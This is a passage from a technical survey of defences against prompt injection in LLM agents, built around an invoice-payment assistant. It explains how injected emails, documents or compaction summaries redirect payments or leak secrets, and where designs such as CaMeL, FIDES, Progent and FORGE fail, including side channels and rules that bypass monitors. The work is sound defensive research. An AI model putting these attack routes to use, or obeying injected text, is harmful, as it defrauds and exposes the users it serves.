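Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied the same problem with an attacker. They used Progent, a defence that turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions for ordinary code to enforce. They had it write a new list for each request. Progent reads the latest user message, and in all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. Progent would therefore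 treat a model's summary as the user's own words.

In one experiment, a user gave an agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the policy and 59% when another did. Policies based on the user's messages never allowed it.

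The newer summarising models were good at spotting injected instructions and flagged 219 of the 220 whose account number or address they kept. But a bare account number isn't an instruction. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that sees only text, with no record of who wrote it. If p_L is its chance of accepting a legitimate record and p_A its chance of accepting a forged one, then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV,

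where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for two kinds of text that nobody could tell apart to 1 for two that are always distinguishable. For a perfect imitation TV is 0, so a system that accepts genuine notices accepts forged ones equally often.

Their remedy gives the agent the summary but gives the policy writer only the user's original messages. The harness attaches a code made with a secret key to each message when it arrives. Before writing a policy, the harness checks that every message is present, unchanged and in order, and it permits no action if the check fails. In 40 attacked test runs in which the agent read the summary, no attacker's action succeeded. When the harness presented the summary as tool output, the agent completed 19 of the users' tasks with this safeguard and 18 without it.

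OpenAI adopted a simpler fix in October 2026, when Codex's reviewer began to attribute summaries to the assistant. The researchers' version of that filter worked as well as their own method within a single process, but it accepted old messages replayed from files that the agent could edit. Neither method helps when the user relies on a document to supply a detail. For example, a clerk who asks the invoice assistant to pay this week's bills leaves the account numbers to the documents.

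Memories also need to expire. In Liu's design, the system stops using a memory as soon as someone revokes, replaces or quarantines any of its sources, so the harness must keep the full chain of sources. The invoice company could also set expiry rules, keeping a note of a supplier's delivery day for a year but ending a payment approval when the payment goes through. If an email later proved hostile, the company could use the chain of sources to find which notes to remove.

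## Keeping untrusted text away from the planner, 2023 to 2026

In most agents, the same model reads untrusted text and decides what to do, so a hostile email from a supplier can affect a decision about a payment. Since 2023, researchers have tried dividing the work between two models, so that the one that controls the tools never sees the email.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed an assistant with two language models. The privileged model, or planner, takes the user's request and calls tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads any untrusted content so that the planner never has to. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them. It stores the result of each step under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the planner only the name.

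Suppose a clerk asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner sends the controller a command to fetch the email, which the controller stores as $VAR1. The planner then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and notifies the planner that the summary is ready. The planner then sends a command to show $VAR2 to the clerk. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, it reaches only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything.

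Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list, such as "invoice", "query" or "other", the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the planner.

This protects the choice of actions but not the values passed to them. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a user who wants to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to find the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and someone who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. Every step still runs as planned, but the document goes to the attacker. An email giving a new bank account number would defeat the invoice assistant in the same way.

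### A program whose values carry their history

Debenedetti and colleagues addressed this flaw in 2025 with CaMeL, short for CApabilities for MachinE Learning. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.

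The interpreter attaches tags to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of CaMeL, these tags record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from an email keeps the email as a source. CaMeL calls the tags capabilities, though they are closer to Denning's labels than to the unforgeable tokens that Hardy preferred. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tags and allows or blocks the call.

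Suppose a clerk asks the invoice assistant to pay Birch's latest invoice. The planner might write this program:

```
email   = latest_email(from = "Birch")
amount  = ask_quarantined("total due", email)
account = ask_quarantined("bank account", email)
pay(account, amount)
```

The company has this rule for payments:

```
rule for pay(account, amount):
    allow if every source of account is either
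        the clerk's request or the supplier register
    otherwise refuse
```

The email contains a hidden line with a new bank account, and the quarantined model returns that account. Its source is the email, so the interpreter refuses the payment. It would also refuse Birch's genuine account number if that came from the email, because the rule depends on the number's source. A working program has to replace the third line:

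```
account = register_lookup("Birch")
```

The name "Birch" comes from the clerk and the account from the register, so the payment goes through. The new account in the email has no effect.

The rule is harder to apply if the clerk asks for all of this week's invoices to be paid. The suppliers' names then come from emails, so every account the program looks up depends partly on text from an email. The company could accept any account the register returns, but an email could then influence which registered supplier gets paid.

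The email also still sets the amount. Someone who has broken into Birch's mailbox could change a bill from $900 to $9,000, and the assistant would pay $9,000 into Birch's real account. The company could add a second condition:

```
    and amount <= contract_limit("Birch")
```

With a limit of $1,000, the attacker could inflate this bill by only $100. Several false invoices could each pass the check, so the company also needs a limit on the total.

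The tags that record who may read each piece of text protect confidential information. Combined with a rule on outgoing mail, they serve the same purpose as Denning's labels and keep Alder's terms out of messages to Birch.

The quarantined model's task is easier than the planner's, so the model can be smaller. A company could run it on its own computers, and the planner's provider would then never see the emails.

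### CaMeL's results and guarantee

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings (office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack) and injections hidden in the data that agents read. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

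The loss can be much larger when tasks depend on untrusted documents. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports running CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished. These figures cover one setting and a different model, so they do not contradict the 77%, but they suggest that a company handling payments should expect to lose more completed tasks than the overall figure implies.

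CaMeL guarantees that untrusted content cannot make the agent call a tool that the planner's program does not call, and that a value can reach a tool only if the policy accepts its tags. Both guarantees assume that the user's request is trustworthy, that the company has labelled its data sources and written its policies correctly, and that the interpreter works. CaMeL does not guarantee that a permitted value is true or that a summary is accurate.

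Narisetty and colleagues say that no injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model. The benchmark counted two successes, which Garby and colleagues describe. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document the attacker had written, an attack CaMeL was not designed to prevent. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching wrongly counted the quotation as a successful injection. All the benchmark's attacks came from a fixed list, and tests of this kind had made earlier defences look stronger than they were.

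### Leaks through what the program does

The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two side channels, which leak information through a program's behaviour instead of the data it sends. One relies on Denning's implicit flows, just as accepting Birch's quote could reveal something about Alder's price. The other uses an error that stops the program, so an observer can learn something by seeing which later steps are missing. The paper discusses timing as a third channel, which CaMeL's implementation makes harder to exploit.

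CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent such leaks by also tagging values with the conditions that control them. But Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL raised a variable's secrecy label only when the program assigned it a new value. If a secret caused the program to skip the assignment, the variable kept its public label, and its unchanged value revealed the secret.

They found another leak in the loop that retries failed programs. This loop is ordinary code outside the interpreter, and CaMeL doesn't track information through it. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and enough attempts can reveal all of it. A third fault was that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made the result count as trusted. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify applies here, because one wrong rule in the interpreter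 can make a sound design insecure.

### FIDES and hidden variables

CaMeL's planner writes its program before seeing any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design whose planner chooses one step at a time and can see some results along the way.

Each value in FIDES has a trust label and a secrecy label. A value that depends on two others is trusted only if both are. The secrecy label can be a list of permitted readers, and only people on both lists may read a value that depends on two others, such as a summary of two contracts.

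The conversation with the planner also has a label, which combines the labels of all its messages. As in Biba's low-water-mark policy, reading one hostile email would make the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES would then refuse any consequential action, such as a payment.

To avoid this, FIDES inspects each field of a tool's result before the result reaches the planner. If a field would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a hidden variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner might receive an email's arrival time but not its text. It can still pass the hidden text to another tool, and the policy can set different rules for each part of that call. For a message, it could require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted body.

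If the planner needs information from a hidden variable, it can query a quarantined model, whose answer goes into another variable. The planner can also read the hidden variable directly, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. These are the percentages of tasks completed with no attack:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent, with policy | FIDES, with policy |
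|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hidden variables recovered some of the performance lost under the policy, except on travel tasks, where the policy already allowed many actions and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

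Without a policy, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, but none succeeded against either agent when a policy was in place. The policy therefore provided the protection, and the hidden variables mainly reduced its drawbacks.

The perfect result also depended on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company doesn't have a list of future attacks, so it might trust a field that an attacker later learns to write in.

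FIDES guarantees only "explicit secrecy", which covers information that passes directly from one value to another. An observer may still learn something about a secret by seeing which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues accepted this because a stricter rule would essentially stop an agent from using any publicly visible tool after reading a secret.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

A company may not need such elaborate tracking if its agent has a narrow job. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend restricting an agent so that, once it has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to do this:

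| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Mislead a user into requesting the wrong action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Make a document misreport itself |
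| Dual model | A planner handles untrusted text only through variable names | Corrupt a value that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt a value, unless a policy checks it |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the database query made from that prompt |

The paper's map-reduce example closely resembles the invoice assistant. An agent has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file classified as an invoice, but the file can't make the agent send other files to a stranger. The attacker gains little, since sending a fake invoice would have had the same effect.

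Context minimisation defends against attacks by the user. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a search for current offers, and the harness then deletes the request, so the model that writes the quote does not receive the instruction.

The researchers applied the patterns to ten kinds of agent. A customer-service chatbot could use the action selector, but they suggested only the dual-model pattern for a software engineering agent, because such an agent has to read a lot of code and documentation written by strangers.

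### What researchers have proved

The CaMeL paper argued that its design was secure but left a formal proof to later work. In 2026 two groups produced computer-checked proofs about agents of this kind.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language called LLMbda in which every value has a label. The conversation with the model also has a label, and all the model's answers, including program code, inherit it. An agent can read an email in a temporary copy of the conversation and then discard the copy. This isolates the email as a quarantined model would, without building two models into the architecture.

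Their main theorem concerns noninterference, which means that information an observer may not see has no effect on what the observer does see. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in secrets. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the results that an outsider could observe in each run, and let d₁ and d₂ be the chances that each run stops without a result. Then

½ Σ |μ − ν| ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2.

If both runs always finish, the right-hand side is zero and the outsider learns nothing. If each run has a 10% chance of not finishing, for instance because a policy might block it, the two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 0.1 on this measure. The theorem also applies to trust. If two inputs differ only in text that an attacker wrote, the trusted results can differ by no more than the same limit.

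The proof covers every program in the language, including code the model writes during a run, as well as the interpreter that calls the model. But a developer must still label the data sources correctly and put the right checks in the tools. The proof also treats the data sources as part of the program, whereas a real bank or mail server is outside the program.

An agent sometimes has to act on untrusted data, so LLMbda has an "endorse" command that marks a value as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing a value cannot cause a secret to leak, but the theorem no longer covers what the agent does with that value. Their agent, Randori, used this command and completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL did with its policies on.

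Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, considers noninterference too strict for useful agents. An assistant that answers meeting requests reveals its owner's calendar on purpose. Dongol therefore compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and the same policy, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of secrets that an attacker can tell apart. The real agent is relatively secure if

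leaks(real agent) ⊆ leaks(imaginary agent).

The assistant is still relatively secure if an injection makes it send the calendar, because an ordinary meeting request would have revealed the same information, but not if the injection makes it send a password reset code.

Dongol proves that a simple rule is enough for any plan. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that secrets and the monitor's replies don't affect when the model follows an injection, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. All tool calls must also go through the monitor.

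The definition's biggest gap for the invoice company is that it covers only leaks, not an injection that sends money to a stranger without revealing a secret. The definition can also be too permissive. Suppose the normal plan lets an outsider guess a secret number and replies only "right" or "wrong". An injection that reveals the whole number still counts as relatively secure, because the outsider could already have distinguished any two numbers with the right guess.

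Dongol also modelled two-model agents. Without tags, the quarantined model could copy private notes into an answer that the agent then sent. With tags like those in CaMeL's normal mode, the agent was secure no matter how the quarantined model behaved, but it refused to send the honest reply. A third agent sent the attacker either 1 or 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers passed the tag check, but which one the agent sent revealed something about the notes. Dongol leaves CaMeL's strict mode to future work.

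### When an email has to decide what happens

If a clerk asks the assistant to read this week's emails and do whatever the suppliers need, the planner can't write a complete program because the steps depend on the emails' contents. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) concludes that the dual-model pattern has no solution for tasks whose steps appear only in untrusted data, since showing that data to the planner would end the isolation.

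Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depended on the data in 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks, but in only 5% of its office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks.

One compromise is to let very little information from the untrusted text reach the planner. In FIDES, the planner can check whether an email contains a meeting request and receive only yes or no. If the answer is yes, a quarantined model extracts the details into a hidden variable, which the planner passes to the calendar. An attacker can cause a false meeting but can't use the answer to give the planner new instructions. A choice among n options lets the attacker convey at most log₂ n bits, so an email that must be classified as an invoice, a query, a complaint or something else can convey at most two. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so their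 results don't show how well this works.

The compromise fails if one of the options is dangerous. If "pay" is on the list, a single answer can start a payment, so the payment rule still has to check where the account came from.

A planner can also accidentally let untrusted text control which tools run. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With its policies off, CaMeL wrote a program that went through the file and had a matching tool call for each kind of instruction. Whoever wrote the file could therefore choose the tools, even though the planner never read it.

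Randori's only failures had a similar cause. Attacks succeeded in two of its 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a text file asked for, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The labels correctly showed that the request came from an untrusted file, but the user had asked the agent to obey it. When Garby and colleagues removed the endorse command, the agent blocked the attack but could no longer do the legitimate version of the task. The company could ask a person to confirm the payment, or require the payee to be in the supplier register.

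### Harm in the text itself

None of these designs prevents a false summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes an inbox summary come out blank. FIDES could require every part of an outgoing message to be trusted, but then the agent could never send anyone a summary of an outsider's email.

The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this kind of harm. Narisetty and colleagues expect it to grow as people act on more text written by agents. The text can also lead the user to carry out the attack. Willison warned in 2023 that an assistant might persuade someone to copy private data into an attacker's website. Because the user does the copying, there is no tool call for a policy to check.

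Labels can at least show users what a summary is based on. FIDES keeps a label on its final answer. An interface could use that label to warn the clerk that the summary relies on a supplier's unverified email, but the clerk would still have to check the contract.

### From prototypes to products

The results for CaMeL, FIDES and Randori come from benchmarks, which are limited evidence of how these designs perform in a company's daily work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes some practical obstacles, including delays of more than ten seconds when the quarantined model processes ten emails. The paper proposes reusing programs for common requests and reading structured data with ordinary code. In the internal tests it reports, these changes reduced token use and waiting time by up to half.

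Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who called CaMeL the first credible defence of its kind, worried about asking ordinary users to do this. If the policies are too strict, users have to approve so many actions that they may stop reading the requests. A policy can also stop a CaMeL program partway through, for example after it has paid half the suppliers in a batch of invoices, because the interpreter checks each call only when it reaches it. *CaMeLoT* proposes verifying the whole program before it starts.

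These defences show signs of commercial use. Narisetty and colleagues refer to a deployed version of FIDES that treats unlabelled data as trusted. This reverses the principle of fail-safe defaults, so a single missing label could let an email authorise a payment. Archestra, which sells software for securing agents, has also published a page about the dual-model pattern, but a vendor's page is weak evidence of how widely customers use the pattern.

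## Rules checked at each tool call, 2025 to 2026

To use CaMeL or FIDES, a company has to rebuild its agent around a new planner. A simpler design leaves the agent as it is and checks each tool call before it runs. Ordinary code compares the call with a policy, then allows it, denies it or asks a person. After a denial, the harness can tell the model why, so that the model can try another approach.

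### A payment policy

The code that checks each tool call can consider the tool's name, its arguments, the user and what has already happened in the session. Earlier events matter because they can make an otherwise safe call dangerous. Microsoft gives the example of a Slack credential that is fine for posting a meeting summary until the agent reads a confidential document.

A short policy for the invoice assistant might be:

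```
deny   pay  if the supplier's bank details changed in the last 14 days
ask    pay  if the account is in the supplier register
            and the amount is over $1,000
allow  pay  if the account is in the supplier register,
            the amount is at most $1,000, and this session's
            payments, including this one, total at most $5,000
deny   any other payment
```

The code reads the rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that fits:

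| Call | What the code finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $900 to Birch's registered account | Details unchanged for a year, no earlier payments this session | Allow |
| Pay $900 to an account number from an email | Account not in the register | Deny |
| Pay $700 to Alder's registered account | Someone changed Alder's details yesterday | Deny |

The payment to Alder meets every condition of the allow rule, but the deny rule comes first. This gives the company time to phone Alder and confirm the change.

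Checking a tool call when the model makes it also reveals things that an earlier review can't. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email add-on whose code sends whatever text the model supplies. A harmless version comes with written instructions to use a fixed template, while a malicious version comes with instructions to include a password. Both versions have the same code, so inspecting it won't distinguish them, but the harness can inspect the actual message when the model calls the mail tool.

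### Progent's rules and updates

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built Progent, a checkpoint of this kind that writes a new policy for each task. Each rule allows or forbids a named tool under certain conditions, which can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. A rule also specifies what happens after a denial: the agent stops, the user decides, or the model receives an error message. Progent checks forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that no rule matches.

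A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the list of tools, then revises it as the agent learns more. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The model writes a policy that allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting there. These add permissions, so they need approval.
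3. The lookup returns the name "alice". The model restricts Slack messages to that name, and Progent applies the change automatically.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ without approval only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

It checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink.

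Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without a defence. Most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

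In both tests, Progent automatically approved every request for more permissions. The researchers chose this to represent a careless user, but it makes the results depend on how well GPT-4o wrote policies, not on the guarantee that permissions only shrink. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

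### Why a model-written policy is less certain

Under a given policy, Progent's code always returns the same result for the same call, but a language model may write different policies for the same request. If the model misreads "pay this week's bills" and allows payments to any account, the code will let the assistant pay an attacker. The solver can't catch this mistake because it compares each new policy with the previous one and has no record of what the clerk meant.

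Even a change that removes permissions can be wrong. In the Slack example, the agent could message anyone until the model restricted it to Alice. A hostile tool result at that point might have led the model to allow messages only to the attacker instead. The solver would have accepted this change because the earlier policy already allowed messages to the attacker.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent to relax its rules when it updates them. Approval of updates prevents this only if the approver rejects the bad ones.

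Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, avoid the problem by never showing untrusted text to the model that writes the policy. Their design, Conseca, gives that model the user's request and information the developer trusts, such as file names and colleagues' email addresses. The model writes rules for the task and a plain-language reason for each, which a person can review. If the user asks for replies to urgent work emails, the policy might allow messages only to work addresses and forbid all deletions.

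In a prototype test with 20 office tasks, the agent completed an average of 12.0 with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that blocked only deletion and none under one that blocked all changes. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. One planted email is little evidence about security, but the exception shows that a model writing a policy without access to the emails has to predict which actions they will legitimately require.

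### FORGE and the history behind a call

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, have people fix the policy before the agent starts. Their system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with links showing which events could have influenced which others. Its policies are in Datalog, a database language suited to following such links. For the invoice assistant, a policy might include:

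```
Untrusted(x) :- FromOutside(x).
Untrusted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Untrusted(y).
Deny(x)      :- ExternalEmail(x), Untrusted(x), Confidential(x).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". Suppose the assistant reads an email from Birch, summarises it and drafts a reply from the summary. The second rule marks the summary as untrusted, then the reply, and would do the same over any number of steps. Similar rules mark anything that depends on a confidential contract. If the reply depends on both the email and the contract, FORGE blocks it.

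Palumbo and colleagues call this a toxic-flow policy and compare it with multi-level security, an older military scheme that lets an agent read files only up to its own clearance and write only to people with at least that clearance. An agent cleared for secret files could never email an outsider without clearance, whatever the email contained. The toxic-flow policy lets the agent read everything and blocks an external email only when untrusted and sensitive material could both have influenced it. This policy is more convenient but allows some accidental leaks, because an agent that has read only confidential files can still send them out by mistake.

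The researchers tested the toxic-flow policy and two clearance levels for multi-level security, with five trials of each. The attack never succeeded, and the agent completed the legitimate task every time. When its only protection was a prompt telling it not to leak data, the agent leaked data in all five trials. The checks worked as intended on one planted document, but the trials are too few to estimate a success rate. An attack that worked 40% of the time would fail five times in a row in about 8% of cases (0.6⁵).

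A larger test on AgentDojo had five rounds, each with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. In all the configurations below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Added defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model chooses the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with a policy from FIDES | 0.6% | 33.2% |
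| FORGE with rules about each action's source | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The FIDES policy blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text. The source rules instead check whether the user requested the action and where its target came from, so the agent can still do some useful work after reading an email. They lowered the task completion rate by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 50 for the FIDES policy. The test used AgentDojo's ordinary agent, which lacks the hidden variables FIDES uses to reduce this loss.

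Rules can also help when nobody is attacking the agent. On simulated airline customer-service tasks, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%. Most of the gain came on tasks where it had blocked a mistaken action and told the agent why.

FORGE's rules can depend on whether a message is confidential, and sometimes only a classifier can judge that. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two messages, one with a 45% chance of being sensitive and the other with a 25% chance. A monitor that ignores anything below 50% would treat both as safe. But the chance that at least one is sensitive could be as high as 70%, because the two risks may not overlap. The paper's method calculates an upper limit on the combined risk and blocks the action if that limit exceeds a threshold. It assumes that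 an attacker can't make the classifier less accurate, which is doubtful for text the attacker wrote.

### Checking where each argument came from

Three papers from autumn 2026 link each argument of a tool call to the source that may supply it. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a list of sensitive arguments, such as a payment's recipient. For each task, a model that reads only trusted input selects a rule for each one. The rule might accept a value only from the user's request, or also from a sender the user named or from protected records. Before a sensitive call, ordinary code checks that the value appears in an accepted source.

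Unlike Progent, ROPE does not have to predict which tools the agent will need. On the AgentDyn benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time without a defence and 0.3% with ROPE. The agent completed 46.7% of tasks without a defence and 36.7% with ROPE. With Progent, it completed 6.7%.

ROPE identifies senders by email authentication, which doesn't help if an attacker has broken into Birch's real mailbox. The invoice company should therefore take the bank account only from the supplier register. Even then, the check establishes only that the account is in the register, so if the assistant has read the entries for both Birch and Alder, a hostile email could still cause it to pay Birch's bill into Alder's account.

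The design by Zheng and colleagues also assigns each field to a source, and it makes permissions temporary. A model proposes a permission for one operation, with a budget and an expiry date, and ordinary code checks the proposal. A permission to pay Birch once would end with that payment, so a later email couldn't use it to make the assistant pay again. The checker wrongly accepted none of 3,746 security-sensitive events in the benchmark replays, which involved no adaptive attacker.

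PACE looks for a path by which untrusted or secret data could reach a dangerous action, and compares the action's actual effects with permissions derived from the user's request. On eight benchmarks, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. It reduced task completion by at most three percentage points.

These results don't test PACE's formal guarantee, which requires a call to pass both checks. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, a call that passed the permission check could go ahead even if the data check had rejected it. The data check can also miss a secret that the model has paraphrased or translated.

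### Defaults and conflicts in commercial products

In March 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) made a policy service for agents generally available. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts calls between agents and tools. The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language for access policies. The gateway denies a call if no rule matches, and a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule (AWS, *Understanding Cedar policies*).

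The draft specification in Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026) has the opposite default, allowing an action when no rule matches. A company can change this default, and Strands Agents documents an integration with Microsoft's toolkit that denies unmatched calls.

The draft denies an action if the policy engine crashes, but missing information can let an action through, because a condition that refers to a missing field counts as false. Suppose the invoice company writes a rule to deny payments when the field "details changed" is true, and the harness doesn't supply that field. The rule then doesn't apply, and under the default setting the payment goes through. The company could prevent this by allowing payments only when the field is present and false.

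Products also differ in what they do when rules conflict. The table covers AWS's service, Microsoft's draft and three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, which are mainly for programming, and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps maintain cloud systems. Google's *Policy engine* is the source for Gemini CLI, and Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* is the source for Azure SRE Agent.

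| Product | Which rule wins |
|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore | Any rule that denies the call |
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow, however specific the rules are |
| Gemini CLI | The rule with the highest priority |
| Microsoft's draft | The rule with the highest priority, unless the company chooses another method |
| Azure SRE Agent | A custom script that allows the call, even if a rule denies it |

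In a system that ranks rules by priority, the payment to Alder could go through if someone gave the allow rule a higher number than the deny rule. Azure SRE Agent lets only administrators create the scripts, and it logs every override, so the company would at least have a record.

A checkpoint can enforce rules only on the calls that pass through it. AWS's gateway doesn't check calls that take another route, and FORGE doesn't cover network connections made outside the software it monitors. Progent can run as a separate proxy without changes to the agent's code, but then it can't check tools built into the agent. These gaps violate Anderson's requirement that the monitor check every access.

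### Who writes and tests the rules

AWS keeps policies outside the agent's code so that security and compliance staff can change them without a programmer. At the invoice company, the finance team knows which payments are normal, and the security team knows how an attacker might exploit an exception. The people who use an agent may have no say in its defaults. Docker warns that the author of a downloaded agent configuration can set the agent to run every tool call without asking the user, unless the user has chosen a stricter setting.

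Staff can describe a rule to AWS's service in ordinary English, and a language model translates it into Cedar. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that software then analyses the result mathematically. The software can find rules that allow everything or that never apply, such as one for customers who are both "Gold" and "Platinum". It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, an exception blocks discounts on limited-edition products, and an administrator adds a condition to it. The exception then covers fewer orders, so the new policy allows more discounts than the old one, even though the edit looks stricter.

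This analysis can't determine whether a consistent rule matches what its author meant. In an example from AWS's documentation, refunds may be "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule requires an amount below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking each translation for written requirements that have no rule and rules that have no written requirement.

Policies also need practical tests. AWS offers a mode that logs each decision without enforcing it. The invoice company could run a month of real payments in this mode to see which genuine suppliers its rules would block. It should then turn enforcement on and try payments that ought to fail, because a correct rule may not be active. For example, Google warns that project-level policies for Gemini CLI currently have no effect, so a deny rule placed there would not block anything.

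### Harm through permitted calls

An attacker may be able to do harm using only calls the policy allows. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. Under the invoice policy above, someone who controlled Birch's mailbox could send five false bills for $1,000 each, and the assistant could pay all of them into Birch's real account in one session. The attacker wouldn't receive the money, but the company would have to recover it.

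The company could also require a matching purchase order for each invoice and refuse to pay the same invoice twice. Each condition needs a reliable record to check against and will block some genuine payments when that record is late or incomplete. Rules on tool calls also don't catch harm in the agent's final answer, and the remaining attacks in FORGE's AgentDojo test succeeded through that answer.

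## Tests of external policies against adaptive attackers, 2025 to 2026

Most of the results for CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and FORGE come from a benchmark whose attacks were not tailored to the defence. Model-level defences also did well in such tests until Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve of them adaptively. In 2026 several groups ran harder tests of external policies. The policies stopped most attacks on agents with narrow, well-defined tools but often blocked the user's work too.

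### How AgentDojo keeps score

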